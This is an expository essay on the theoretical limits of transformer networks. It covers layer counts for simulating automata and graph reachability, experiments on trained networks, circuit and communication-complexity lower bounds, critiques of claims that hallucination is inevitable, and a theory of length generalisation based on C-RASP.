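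The predictions depend on the weights applying the same rule correctly at every point on the tape. For a Lag system, we can check this case by case. An ordinary chain of thought has too many possible contexts to check, and small error rates add up. If each step is right 99.99% of the time and errors are independent and never corrected, a chain of 65,536 steps is entirely right about 0.14% of the time. For the whole chain to be right half the time, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 95,000 steps.

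Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search procedure. Models that kept their contexts short by summarising their work reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that wrote one long chain failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models did better on long contexts, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference.

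## How long an input can a network of given depth handle?

A chain of thought gives a model more sequential steps by adding tokens. Within a single forward pass, extra steps have to come from extra layers, and the theorems that place transformers in TC0 hold the number of layers constant. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, let the number of layers grow in proportion to log n. They proved that these transformers can recognise any regular language, which covers tracking five objects through a series of swaps, and can tell whether a graph contains a path between two given points. Under the usual conjectures, constant-depth transformers can't do either task at every length.

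The proofs count layers exactly, so we can also start from a network's depth and work out how long an input it can handle. The proofs use 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for strings of length n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A network with 32 layers can therefore handle strings up to length 64, since the formula gives 29 layers at that length and 33 at length 65. We couldn't get a result for a specific depth from the TC0 bound. This result doesn't establish the length at which every 32-layer network must fail, which is a harder question.

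### Combining symbols in pairs

A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time, so a string of n symbols seems to require n steps in a row. But each symbol acts as a function that sends every state to a next state, and we can compose these functions in any grouping as long as we keep their order. In the example of the five objects, a network can combine the first and second rearrangements while it combines the third and fourth, then combine the two results. For eight symbols, this takes three levels:

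| Level | Active positions | What each active position holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8 | its own symbol |
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | the product of 2 symbols |
| 2 | 4, 8 | the product of 4 symbols |
| 3 | 8 | the product of all 8 |

At each level, an active position uses attention to fetch the product from the active position before it. The feed-forward network then looks up the combined product in a table. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so the table has 14,400 entries however long the input is. Other automata can require far larger tables, because an automaton with ten states can have as many as 10^10 functions from states to states.

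If the length isn't a power of two, some products are left over. With six symbols, position 6 holds the product of symbols 5 and 6 after the first level and has no partner at the next. An end marker after the last symbol collects this product and later puts the product of symbols 1 to 4 in front of it.

Each level takes four layers. Part of that depth is used to subtract old products when replacing them with new ones, because a transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives and can't overwrite it. After the last level, the end marker needs one more level to collect the final product and one more layer to check whether that product takes the starting state to an accepting state. The total is 4(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) + 1, or 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5, layers.

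The same tree works for any associative operation that a few layers can carry out on two items, such as multiplying fixed-size matrices of 0s and 1s. It is unclear whether a transformer of logarithmic depth can multiply even two matrices of arbitrary whole numbers. The paper gives no layer count for evaluating logical formulas and leaves that problem for future work.

### Separate layers or one repeated block

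The count of four layers per level assumes that the layers can differ. At level ℓ, a position is active if its number is a multiple of 2^ℓ, and the weights for that level can have ℓ built in. This produces a different network for each maximum length n, but each network is also correct on all shorter strings, as a deployed model has to be.

The paper's main theorem is about a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and uses one set of weights for every input length. Because the weights of a repeated block can't contain the level number, each position counts the active positions up to and including itself, and stays active if the count is even. Checking whether a count is even takes seven layers, because the network has no built-in way to find remainders. Every position first computes the remainder for its own number, and the network then reads the remainder for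 a count of c from position c.

The looped network needs 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers, so 32 layers guarantee success only on strings of up to 4 symbols, and 80 layers on strings of up to 256. The version with separate layers is much stronger. It is also closer to practice, because the deployed model has a maximum length and layers that differ from one another. This is an exception to the earlier point that theorems with one set of weights for all lengths are closer to how people use models.

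Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, had already used a tree to simulate any automaton in logarithmic depth. For an automaton with q states, their construction needs only vectors of length proportional to q and feed-forward layers of width proportional to q². But its weights depend on the input length, and Merrill and Sabharwal object that it also leaves out residual connections (the additions that make housekeeping necessary) and uses non-standard position vectors, so it is unclear whether a standard transformer could implement it. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the vectors in the softmax version have constant size, so positions become harder to tell apart as the maximum length N increases. To compensate, the query and key weights have to grow about as fast as N·log N. Their own version lets the width grow as log N instead.

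### 64 symbols or 107?

With a layer count of 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5, a 32-layer network has room for six levels, which is enough for 64 symbols. An 80-layer network has room for 18 levels, or 262,144 symbols. Both symbol limits drop by one if the end marker counts as a symbol. The paper's introduction gives higher numbers, and its formal corollary gives lower ones. The table also includes the results for graphs, where the layer count is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ for n vertices (points).

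| Where the limit comes from | Symbols, 32 layers | Symbols, 80 layers | Vertices, 32 layers | Vertices, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact layer count | 64 | 262,144 | 128 | about 2.1 billion |
| the paper's introduction | 107 | 440,000 | 128 | 2.1 billion |
| the paper's corollaries | 54 | about 220,000 | 64 | about 1.1 billion |

The introduction's figures for strings match 2^((d−5)/4), where d is the number of layers, which is the result of solving the formula for n without rounding up. At 32 layers, this implies a tree with 6.75 levels, but the number of levels must be whole. A string of 107 symbols needs seven levels and therefore 33 layers, one more than the network has. Similarly, a string of 440,000 symbols needs 81 layers, one more than an 80-layer network has. For graphs, the division gives a whole number at both depths, so the introduction agrees with the exact count.

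The corollaries replace ⌈log₂ n⌉ with log₂ n + 1, which is always larger, and get bounds of 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 for strings and 2^((d−20)/2) for graphs. Both bounds are correct, but they can understate the length the construction handles by up to half.

Every four extra layers double the length of string that the construction can handle. To cover a window of 131,072 tokens, it needs 17 levels and 73 layers, fewer than the 80 in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

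A bound on depth means little without a bound on width, because a wide enough network of constant depth can hold a lookup table. Liu and colleagues also describe an intermediate case in which each of √n layers processes √n symbols at once, but this requires width exponential in √n unless the construction uses the automaton's structure. Merrill and Sabharwal's corollary doesn't mention width, so taken literally it is a weak claim. It is valuable because the width in its proof depends on the automaton and doesn't grow with string length.

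Even networks of modest width can also exceed the limit of 64 symbols on many regular languages, because these languages don't require a tree. Liu and colleagues show that one layer is enough for PARITY if the feed-forward network can get wider as the input gets longer, and that two layers can track a walker who moves left and right along a corridor with walls at both ends. More generally, they prove that a constant number of layers is enough for every "solvable" automaton, roughly one that can be built from counters and simple memory units. An automaton that tracks all rearrangements of five objects is not solvable in this sense, and the tree matters most for harder automata like this one.

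### Doubling the length of a path

The input to the graph problem is a table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge leads from vertex i to vertex j. The task is to decide whether a path leads from a given start vertex to a given target vertex. When edges are one-way, the problem is NL-complete, so constant-depth transformers can't solve it for graphs of every size unless TC0 = NL.

The network checks all pairs of vertices in parallel for a short connecting path, then repeatedly doubles the path length it allows, rather than following one path edge by edge. Let B(i, j) be 1 if a path of at most L edges leads from i to j. A path of at most 2L edges leads from i to j exactly when some midpoint k has B(i, k) and B(k, j) both equal to 1. Starting from single edges, three doublings cover all paths of up to eight edges. In a graph with n vertices, a path that visits no vertex twice has fewer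 than n edges, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ doublings are always enough.

Each doubling takes two layers. The input includes n³ padding tokens, one for each triple (i, k, j). In the first layer, the token for (i, k, j) fetches B(i, k) and B(k, j) and outputs 1 if both are 1. In the second, the token for the pair (i, j) averages these outputs over all n choices of k. The average is at least 1/n if any midpoint k gives a 1, and 0 otherwise, so comparing it with 1/(2n) gives the new value of B(i, j). The network also needs 17 layers at the beginning, mostly to work out which pair or triple each position represents, and one at the end to read the answer. The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

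Most of the input is padding. The graph takes n² tokens and the padding takes n³, plus up to 2n more to name the start and the target. The largest graph that fits in a window of 131,072 tokens has 50 vertices and needs 127,500 tokens before the start and target are added. A graph with 51 vertices would need 135,252. With 50 vertices, the construction takes six doublings and 30 layers, so it doesn't need more than 30 layers for any graph that fits in this window.

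A graph with 128 vertices, the limit the paper gives for 32 layers, would take about 2.1 million tokens, or 16 such windows. A graph with 2.1 billion vertices, the limit for 80 layers, would take about 10^28 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits at 80 layers "practically unbounded", which is reasonable for strings but not for graphs. Even without padding, the table of edges would fill the window at about 361 vertices. A list of edges would be much shorter for a graph with few edges, but the theorem doesn't cover that format.

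Most language models also couldn't run this construction as written. The positions for pairs come before the padding tokens but have to read from them, so some attention heads must attend to later positions, which the heads of a text-generating model can't do.

For graph problems, adding width can be better than adding depth. Yehudai et al. (2025) found in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* that wide, shallow models were as accurate as deep ones on some tasks, and much faster to train and run because hardware can process a wide layer in parallel. They also proved that some other graph problems require the width to grow quadratically.

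### How deep do trained networks have to be?

Training might not find the weights in the construction, or might find others that work with fewer layers. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a sequence of these rearrangements, and at every position the network must output the product of all of them so far. A random guess would be right one time in 60.

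They trained ordinary transformers, with separate weights for each layer, on 100 million sequences. In one series, the vectors had width 512 and the depth was 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers. In the other, the depth was 6 layers and the width was 128, 256, 512 or 1,024. For each network, they recorded the last position at which its accuracy on held-out sequences was at least 95%. They trained several copies of each size from different random starting points and kept only the best result.

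Training on long sequences from the start didn't work, possibly because errors at early positions made the training signal at later ones too noisy. The researchers therefore started with sequences of 2 elements and kept doubling the length. The main text gives lengths of up to 1,024, but the appendix gives maximum training lengths of 128 for the earlier runs, including all those that varied width, and 512 for the later ones.

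For the networks of width 512, the best-fitting line was

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, with r² = 0.93,

where d is the number of layers and n is the longest sequence the network could handle. An r² of 1 would be a perfect fit. For the networks with 6 layers and width w, the line was

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, with r² = 0.98.

Each doubling of the length therefore required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. Doubling the width increased the length a network could handle by only about 7 elements. According to the second line, a 6-layer network would need a width of about 26,000 to handle 64 elements and about 12 million to handle 128.

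Merrill and Sabharwal compare the slopes, 4.8 and 4, and describe the trained networks as perhaps slightly more wasteful than necessary. The lengths themselves suggest the opposite:

| Layers | Length from the fitted line | Length the construction guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 12 | 55 | 2 |
| 18 | 132 | 8 |
| 24 | 313 | 16 |

The slightly worse slope would cancel this advantage only at about 109 layers and 67 million elements. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the construction has to be right every time and the trained networks only 95% of the time. Still, the trained networks seem to do something more efficient than using four layers for each pairwise product. They might combine three elements at once, which would take a table of 216,000 entries instead of 3,600. The researchers measured only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the networks use a tree.

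The evidence for a logarithmic trend in depth is fairly good over the tested range of about 20 to 300 elements, but it has one small bias. The 24-layer networks got eight runs, while most other depths got three to five. Keeping the best of more runs favours the deepest networks, so each doubling of input length may take slightly more than 4.8 layers.

The evidence on width is weaker because it comes from only four points. The fitted line implies that the required width grows exponentially with the input length n, whereas the theory predicts only that it grows faster than any polynomial, and only if TC0 ≠ NC1. A curve on which n grows as w^0.6 can stay within about three elements of the fitted line at all four widths, and it would make the required width polynomial in n. The experiment shows that extra width helped much less than extra depth at these sizes.

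Brösamle and Eckstein take these results as a sign that logarithmic depth might be necessary for training transformers to simulate certain automata. That is plausible for networks of this width trained this way. Extending the fitted line to 32 layers predicts success on about 1,000 elements, but the experiments did not test this.

These small networks were trained only on A5 sequences, with the right answer given at every position and sequence lengths that gradually increased. Language models are trained very differently, so a 32-layer language model could fail to track the objects after 20 rearrangements, when it has to answer in a single pass, without contradicting the theorem or the experiment. But that failure would be hard to attribute to having too few layers, since the construction handles 64 rearrangements with 32 layers and the small trained networks handled more than 20 with far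 fewer.

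## Can a task be proved too hard for a network of stated size?

The tree construction shows that some 32-layer network can combine 64 symbols, but not whether another 32-layer network could combine 10,000. To rule that out, we would need a lower bound, which is a proof that every network below a stated size gets some input of a stated length wrong. A few such proofs exist, but none is about tracking objects or evaluating formulas. One covers networks of any depth at realistic input lengths, but it concerns a much harder logic problem and applies equally to any other computer. The proofs that rely on how attention works apply at realistic lengths only to single-layer networks.

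### Why TC0 ≠ NC1 gives no number

A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 wouldn't necessarily give us such a bound. The statement would be true whether circuits of depth 1,000 first failed on logical formulas of length 50 or length 10^100. We might be able to work out the length from the details of the proof, but not from the conclusion alone.

The lower bounds that need no conjecture are far too weak to fill the gap. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) reports that the best ones for threshold circuits of depth d have the form n^(1 + c^−d), where c is a constant above 1. They count wires, meaning the total number of inputs to all the gates. The circuit for a one-layer transformer in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* already has a depth of more than 12. If c were 2, the bound at depth 12 and n = 131,072 would be about 131,450 wires, which exceeds the number of input bits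 by fewer than 400. A circuit for a single attention layer needs on the order of n² wires, or 17 billion, so the bound can't exclude even one layer. Proving a bound of n^(1 + 1/d) would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

### Counting networks and functions

A simple counting argument gives a numerical limit for a network of stated size. A billion 16-bit weights hold 1.6 × 10^10 bits, so a single architecture with that many weights can compute at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10) different functions. A yes-or-no function of 34 bits has a truth table with 2^34 entries, about 1.72 × 10^10, so there are 2^(1.72 × 10^10) such functions. The architecture can compute at most one in 2^(1.18 × 10^9) of them.

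With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a 34-bit input is only two tokens long. So for almost every way of assigning yes or no to pairs of tokens, no setting of the billion weights gets every pair right. The argument doesn't depend on the number of layers or on any conjecture. It also covers chain of thought if the model always picks its most likely token, because the weights then determine the final answer for each pair.

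A thousand times as many weights would raise the limit only from 34 bits to 44. Allowing the network to make mistakes doesn't raise it much either. For almost every function of 40 bits, the billion-weight architecture can't get even 60% of the inputs right.

But the counting argument doesn't identify a single hard function. A typical function of 34 bits has no pattern, so the only way to specify it is to write out all 17 billion answers. PARITY on 34 bits, by contrast, needs only 33 two-input gates. Any task that people can describe in a few sentences is exceptional in this way. The counting argument limits how many unrelated facts a network can memorise, but we can learn little from it about such a task.

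Circuit theorists also struggle to prove that a specific problem needs a large circuit. Claude Shannon showed by counting in 1949 that most functions of n bits need about 2^n/n two-input gates, which is about 500 million for 34 bits. But in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, Stockmeyer and Meyer reported in 2002 that nobody had proved a lower bound above about 3n gates, or about 102 gates for 34 bits, for circuits of unrestricted depth solving any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

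### A logic problem that needs 10^125 gates

For problems harder than those in NP, researchers can name a function and prove that it needs an enormous circuit. Stockmeyer and Meyer did this in work that first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis. They were responding to an earlier form of the finiteness objection. A lookup table makes any finite problem fast, so they counted gates instead of measuring running time.

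Their problem is to decide whether a sentence in a logic called WS1S is true. The sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. They can state that one number is less than another, that y = x + 4, or that x belongs to a set, and can combine these statements with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". For example, the sentence "every finite set with at least one member has a largest member" is true.

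The alphabet has 63 symbols, so each symbol takes six bits. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any circuit that decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols, or 3,660 bits, has more than 10^125 gates. They estimated that the known universe has room for at most 10^125 protons. A circuit that uses random bits, and only has to be right with probability 2/3 on each sentence, also needs more than 10^125 gates once sentences can have up to 614 symbols.

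The proof resembles the Berry paradox, in which a short phrase names a number that supposedly has no short name. Some functions of a given number of bits need very large circuits. The proof orders all functions of that many bits alphabetically by truth table and takes the first one that needs a circuit of the maximum size. A short sentence in the logic can express "this function outputs 1 on input x", so a circuit that decides such sentences can compute the function with a few extra gates. The deciding circuit must therefore be almost as large as the circuit the function needs.

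The theorem's general formula gives a lower bound of more than 4 billion gates at 482 symbols, and each extra symbol multiplies the bound by roughly ten. That growth is fast enough to prove a limit on real models. Suppose a transformer with a trillion weights fills a window of 131,072 tokens with its chain of thought. It performs fewer than 10^18 multiplications and additions. If we allow a generous 10,000 gates for each operation, a single circuit with fewer than 10^22 gates could do the whole computation. But by the formula, a circuit that correctly decides every sentence of up to 495 symbols needs more than 10^22 gates. So the model must get at least one of these sentences wrong, whatever its weights are.

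That is an unconditional limit on a network of stated size, at a length that easily fits in its context window. It isn't specific to transformers, since it applies to any computer that does the same amount of computation. The method also doesn't extend to evaluating formulas or tracking objects. It needs a problem that can encode exponentially large computations, and formula evaluation has polynomial-size circuits. If a transformer can't evaluate long formulas in one pass, that is because it has too few layers, and a proof has to use how layers work.

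### Composing two functions in one layer

Proofs that a task is too hard for a network of stated size come from communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each holds a different part of the input. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou apply it to function composition in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). A prompt lists n facts such as "the mother of John is Helen", then n facts such as "Helen is a doctor", and asks for the profession of John's mother. A single layer has to produce the answer at the token "John".

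Before the layer runs, the vector at that token contains nothing about Helen, so an attention head can't search for her profession. The layer would have to bring back the whole list of professions in compressed form. Peng and colleagues turn this into a proof with three people:

- Xavier knows the person in the question, x.
- Grace knows the first list, a function g.
- Faye knows the second list, a function f.

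Xavier has to work out f(g(x)). Grace can tell him anything, so we can assume she tells him g(x). But Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to work for every possible value. There are n^n possible functions f, so if she sends fewer than n·log₂ n bits, two different functions must produce the same message. If g(x) is an input where those functions differ, Xavier can't know the answer.

A single attention layer would give them a cheap way to communicate. The output of a head is one weighted sum divided by another, and Faye can add up her own tokens' share of both sums and send the totals to Xavier. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, this takes H(d+1)p bits. The layer must therefore fail on some prompt whenever

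H(d+1)p < n·log₂ n.

For a layer with 64 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 132,096 bits. The bound applies once each list has about 9,950 facts. At six tokens per fact, the prompt has about 119,000 tokens, so it fits in a 131,072-token window. If the sums use 32 bits, the threshold rises to about 18,600 facts per list.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the error rate for random lists. With 20,000 facts in each list, the layer with 16-bit numbers gives a wrong answer at least 18% of the time. This lower bound never exceeds one third, however long the lists are.

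Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky (2023) proved an earlier bound of this kind for the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero modulo a large number. Peng and colleagues report that one layer can't do this even on fairly short prompts, though it can find two such numbers. An attention score compares two positions at a time, which is enough for pairs but not for triples. Proofs of this type often start from a classical result about two people who each hold a list of n bits. They have to exchange about n bits to find out whether both lists have a 1 in the same place.

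Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of chain-of-thought tokens one layer must write to apply a function many times in a row. The bound grows as √(n/(Hdp)). With the proof's constant of 1/100 and the same layer's Hdp of 131,072, it doesn't reach one token until the function has 1.3 billion entries.

### Two layers or more

The argument with Faye and Xavier fails for transformers with two or more layers, and large language models have dozens. After the first layer, the vector at each of Faye's tokens can depend on everything else in the prompt, so she can't compute her share of the second layer's sums alone. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that no similar two-person argument can succeed, because for every way of dividing N input bits equally between two people, some small two-layer transformer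 computes a function that requires them to exchange at least N/2 bits.

Chen and colleagues found a way around this for networks in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models. Their task applies L functions in sequence. Each function after the first takes the previous result and part of a query. The prompt describes the functions in reverse order of use, with the longest description first, and ends with the query. The tokens that describe the final function come first, so they can't receive information about the rest of the prompt.

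The proof works through the layers one at a time. After each layer, it keeps a large set of possible early functions that would all have sent exactly the same information to the later tokens. After L layers, at least two versions of the final function are still consistent with everything the last token has received, yet they give different answers to the query. The network must therefore be wrong for one of them. In its simplest form, the theorem is that L layers fail whenever

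Hdp ≤ n^(1/16^L).

The proof relies on no conjecture. The bound is sharp in the number of layers because a network with L + 1 layers can do the task even if Hdp grows only as a power of log n. A single layer that writes L intermediate tokens can do it too. Encoders, in which tokens also attend to later ones, need only about log L layers. Proving a comparable lower bound for encoders would require a breakthrough on threshold circuits.

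The input lengths in the proof, however, are impractical. For two layers with Hdp = 131,072, the proof's explicit parameters give a prompt of more than 10^700 tokens. For 80 layers, the length has more than 10^75 digits. If n is instead fixed at 131,072, the simple condition holds for one layer only if Hdp is at most 2 bits.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the result to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation because it replaces the softmax with a running summary of fixed size. It proves that L − 1 layers of ordinary attention can't compose L functions, even with 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention after each. For L = 2, one ordinary layer followed by 4,096 linear layers can't compose two functions. The prompts in the proof can have up to (Hdp)^(4·16^L) tokens.

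| Bound | Network, with Hdp = 131,072 | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, two functions | one layer | about 9,950 facts per list |
| Peng and colleagues, repeated function | one layer with a chain of thought | 1.3 billion entries |
| Chen and colleagues | two layers | more than 10^700 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | 80 layers | a number of tokens with more than 10^75 digits |
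| *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* | one ordinary layer, 4,096 linear layers | at most about 10^5,240 tokens |

Only the first of these bounds applies within a real context window, and it covers one-layer models, which nobody deploys as language models. The multi-layer theorems are still evidence that adding a layer can matter more than adding a lot of width. The input lengths in those theorems come from a worst-case proof that loses a large factor at every layer, so real networks might fail at much shorter lengths. Peng and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, which lets Grace encode her message in the best possible way, while real attention can send only weighted sums.

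### An operation budget

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) applies complexity theory directly to models in use. It estimates that a transformer takes about N²·d operations to process N tokens with vectors of length d, whatever the tokens mean. Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model, for example, always performed 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations on 17-token inputs. A model can't correctly carry out a task that requires more operations than it performs. The paper concludes that language models, and agents built on them, "will unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks of cubic complexity or higher.

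One forward pass has a fixed budget of operations, but the formula badly underestimates it on short inputs. With d = 3,072, it gives about 890,000 operations for 17 tokens, roughly 120,000 times too few, because it leaves out the multiplications by the weight matrices. Showing that a task exceeds the budget is a larger problem. Sikka and Sikka cite the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem implies that some problems can be solved in time n³ but not in time n².

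This step needs asymptotics because the theorem compares growth rates for programs that work at every input length. Its proof constructs hard problems by diagonalisation, the technique used to prove the halting problem unsolvable. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular task is one of these problems, or that a 1,000-token prompt needs more operations than a given model performs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), published a few months before *Hallucination Stations*, warns that the practical implications of computability theorems proved by diagonalisation need careful discussion.

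The examples in *Hallucination Stations* have the same gap, because they count the steps of one method rather than the fewest steps any method could take:

- **Matrix multiplication.** The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n×n matrices. But the matrices have 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n² and the budget of N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d. For 100×100 matrices, that is a million multiplications against a budget of 400 million times d.
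- **Listing all strings of k symbols.** With two symbols there are 2^k strings, but the model also gets a new forward pass for every token it writes. At one token per symbol, it can list all strings of 13 symbols within a window of 131,072. Sikka and Sikka also include the question of how many such strings exist, which needs no list at all.
- **Checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest.** Comparing it with every other route means checking about 10^17 of them. An exact method published by Michael Held and Richard Karp in 1962 takes about 20² × 2^20 steps, or 420 million, far fewer than the operations the Llama model spends on 17 tokens.

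The operation count doesn't rule these tasks out, but a transformer may still be unable to arrange its operations in the right order to do them. The count would rule out a task whose proven minimum number of operations exceeds what the model can perform, such as the logic problem of Stockmeyer and Meyer.

Sikka and Sikka give two replies to the objection that reasoning models write long chains of thought. The first is that each step still has the same limited complexity, but this ignores that the total computation available grows with the number of steps. The second, that many tasks would need far more tokens than the model is allowed, is better, but it has to be checked task by task and no longer depends on the hierarchy theorem. Vishal Sikka has also narrowed the claim. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes him as telling Wired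 that the limit applies to "a pure LLM" and that components built around the model can overcome it.

### Problems that may need many steps in sequence

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, make a more careful argument, based on depth instead of the total number of operations. They propose that progress on many important tasks requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it is outside TC, the class of problems with polynomial-size threshold circuits whose depth grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. TC contains both TC0 and NC1.

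One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A table with eight entries gives each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell in row N is P-complete, so it is outside TC unless TC = P. They conclude that transformers limited to a single forward pass are "provably incapable of solving general instances" of this and several other problems, including mathematical question answering.

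The proof assumes that TC ≠ P and that the problems are outside TC. For Rule 110, the second assumption follows from the first. For mathematical questions, the paper argues only that the second is likely, because solving a word problem resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit.

According to the paper's clarification, the result is asymptotic, with the network's parameters and the number of forward passes staying fixed while the problem size grows. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if we only ask about the first 100 rows of Rule 110. A network can also advance k rows at once by using a table with 2^(2k+1) entries, which is 131,072 entries for 8 rows and 8.6 billion for 16. If each layer of a 96-layer network could apply the 8-row table, the network would reach row 768. We don't know whether a network of the same size could get further with a better method, and a proof that TC ≠ P wouldn't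 settle the question.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many instances of a serial problem may be easy to solve in parallel, and that a shallow network might reach respectable average accuracy. They also exclude networks of exponential width as impractical.

Measurements at particular sizes support their practical advice better than the theorem does. In Humanoid, a simulated robot-control task, networks with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed networks with 4 layers of width 4,096, which have over 100 times as many weights between their hidden layers. On several sets of competition mathematics problems, one long chain of thought beat a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. These results don't confirm the theorem, because nobody has proved that the tasks are outside TC, and a deeper network may do better simply because training finds a good solution more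 easily.

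## When does a result about all lengths predict a trained model's behaviour?

A network is trained only on inputs of limited length. A theorem about all lengths therefore predicts the trained model's behaviour only to the extent that the model applies the same rule to longer inputs. A proof that transformers are in TC0 doesn't show that it will, because the proof covers every setting of the weights, including those that work on short inputs and fail on longer ones.

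Length generalisation can vary a lot even within one task. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to add 15-digit numbers, couldn't add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones. Adding two numbers is in AC0, so the task was well within TC0 in both cases.

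### A limit transformer

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked when training on short inputs is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour on long ones. They mainly studied transformers with a learned position table. No single network of this kind covers all lengths, so they considered a sequence T₁, T₂, T₃, …, in which Tₙ has a context of n tokens.

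To reason about the whole sequence at once, they defined a limit transformer, a mathematical object that nobody trains. It accepts inputs of every length, with a fixed number of layers, fixed width and fixed precision for its parameters. Position vectors of fixed size can distinguish only a limited number of positions, so each attention score also gets an extra term that depends on the two positions:

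s(i, j) = (query at i) · (key at j) + φ(j, i).

Huang and colleagues put two conditions on the use of positions. The position vectors must repeat after a fixed number of positions, and φ must depend only on the distance between i and j and be zero beyond some fixed distance. A head can then attend to the previous token or to every second token, but it can't use position alone to attend to one particular distant token.

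Their theorem also assumes an idealised learning procedure. For each n, the procedure receives the correct outputs for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. Among the networks with context n that reproduce every one of these outputs, it picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for position-based attention between distant tokens. It doesn't include width.

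The theorem is that the following two statements are equivalent:

- Some limit transformer that meets both conditions computes the target function.
- The complexity scores stay below a fixed limit as n grows, and there is a length N₀ beyond which every Tₙ is right on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length the procedure saw.

The proof works by elimination. Because the scores are bounded, the infinitely many networks can implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, and the procedure discards it once n/2 reaches that length. Eventually only correct algorithms are left, so N₀ exists, but the proof gives no way to calculate it.

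Unlike this procedure, ordinary training uses only a sample of the inputs, may not fit them perfectly and is not guaranteed to find the simplest solution. It also has no explicit penalty term for attention between distant positions, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation tends to keep this term small in wide networks. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect length generalisation on certain tasks, but experiments are needed to show whether real training behaves similarly.

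### Which tasks have a limit transformer?

To identify such tasks, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that have some property, add or subtract counts, and compare them. For example, this program checks whether brackets match:

1. At each position, count the opening and closing brackets so far.
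2. Mark the position as bad if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. At the end, accept if there are no bad positions and the two counts are equal.

Any C-RASP program works for every length and can be translated into a limit transformer. The theorem therefore guarantees length generalisation for matching brackets, MAJORITY and strings of a's, b's and c's in three equal blocks. An extended version of the language can also use repeating positions and fixed distances, which lets a program check whether a string of a's has even length.

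PARITY has no C-RASP program, even in the extended version. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network does compute PARITY correctly, but this is no contradiction because its position vectors contain i/N, which never repeats. Limit transformers that meet the two conditions also can't copy arbitrary strings or add n-digit numbers, which Huang and colleagues prove using communication complexity. If an input has 2N tokens, about log N bits of information about the first half are enough to compute everything the network does in the second half, but copying an arbitrary string needs far more. This kind of argument fails for ordinary transformers after one layer, but it works here at any depth because the network can use positions only in limited ways.

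Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. A test string counted as correct only if the output was right at every step. The transformers generalised on all 13 languages that have a program in the extended version of C-RASP. They failed on the other four, which had been proved to have no such program. The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. For instance, copying was easy when no symbol occurred twice, a case with a C-RASP program, and hard when symbols repeated.

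All 25 tasks are in TC0, so the TC0 bound couldn't have predicted any of these differences. There is good evidence that C-RASP predicts them, but only for inputs up to three times the training length. The researchers also chose training settings partly by how well they worked on inputs of up to 100 tokens, which favoured models that work beyond 50 tokens.

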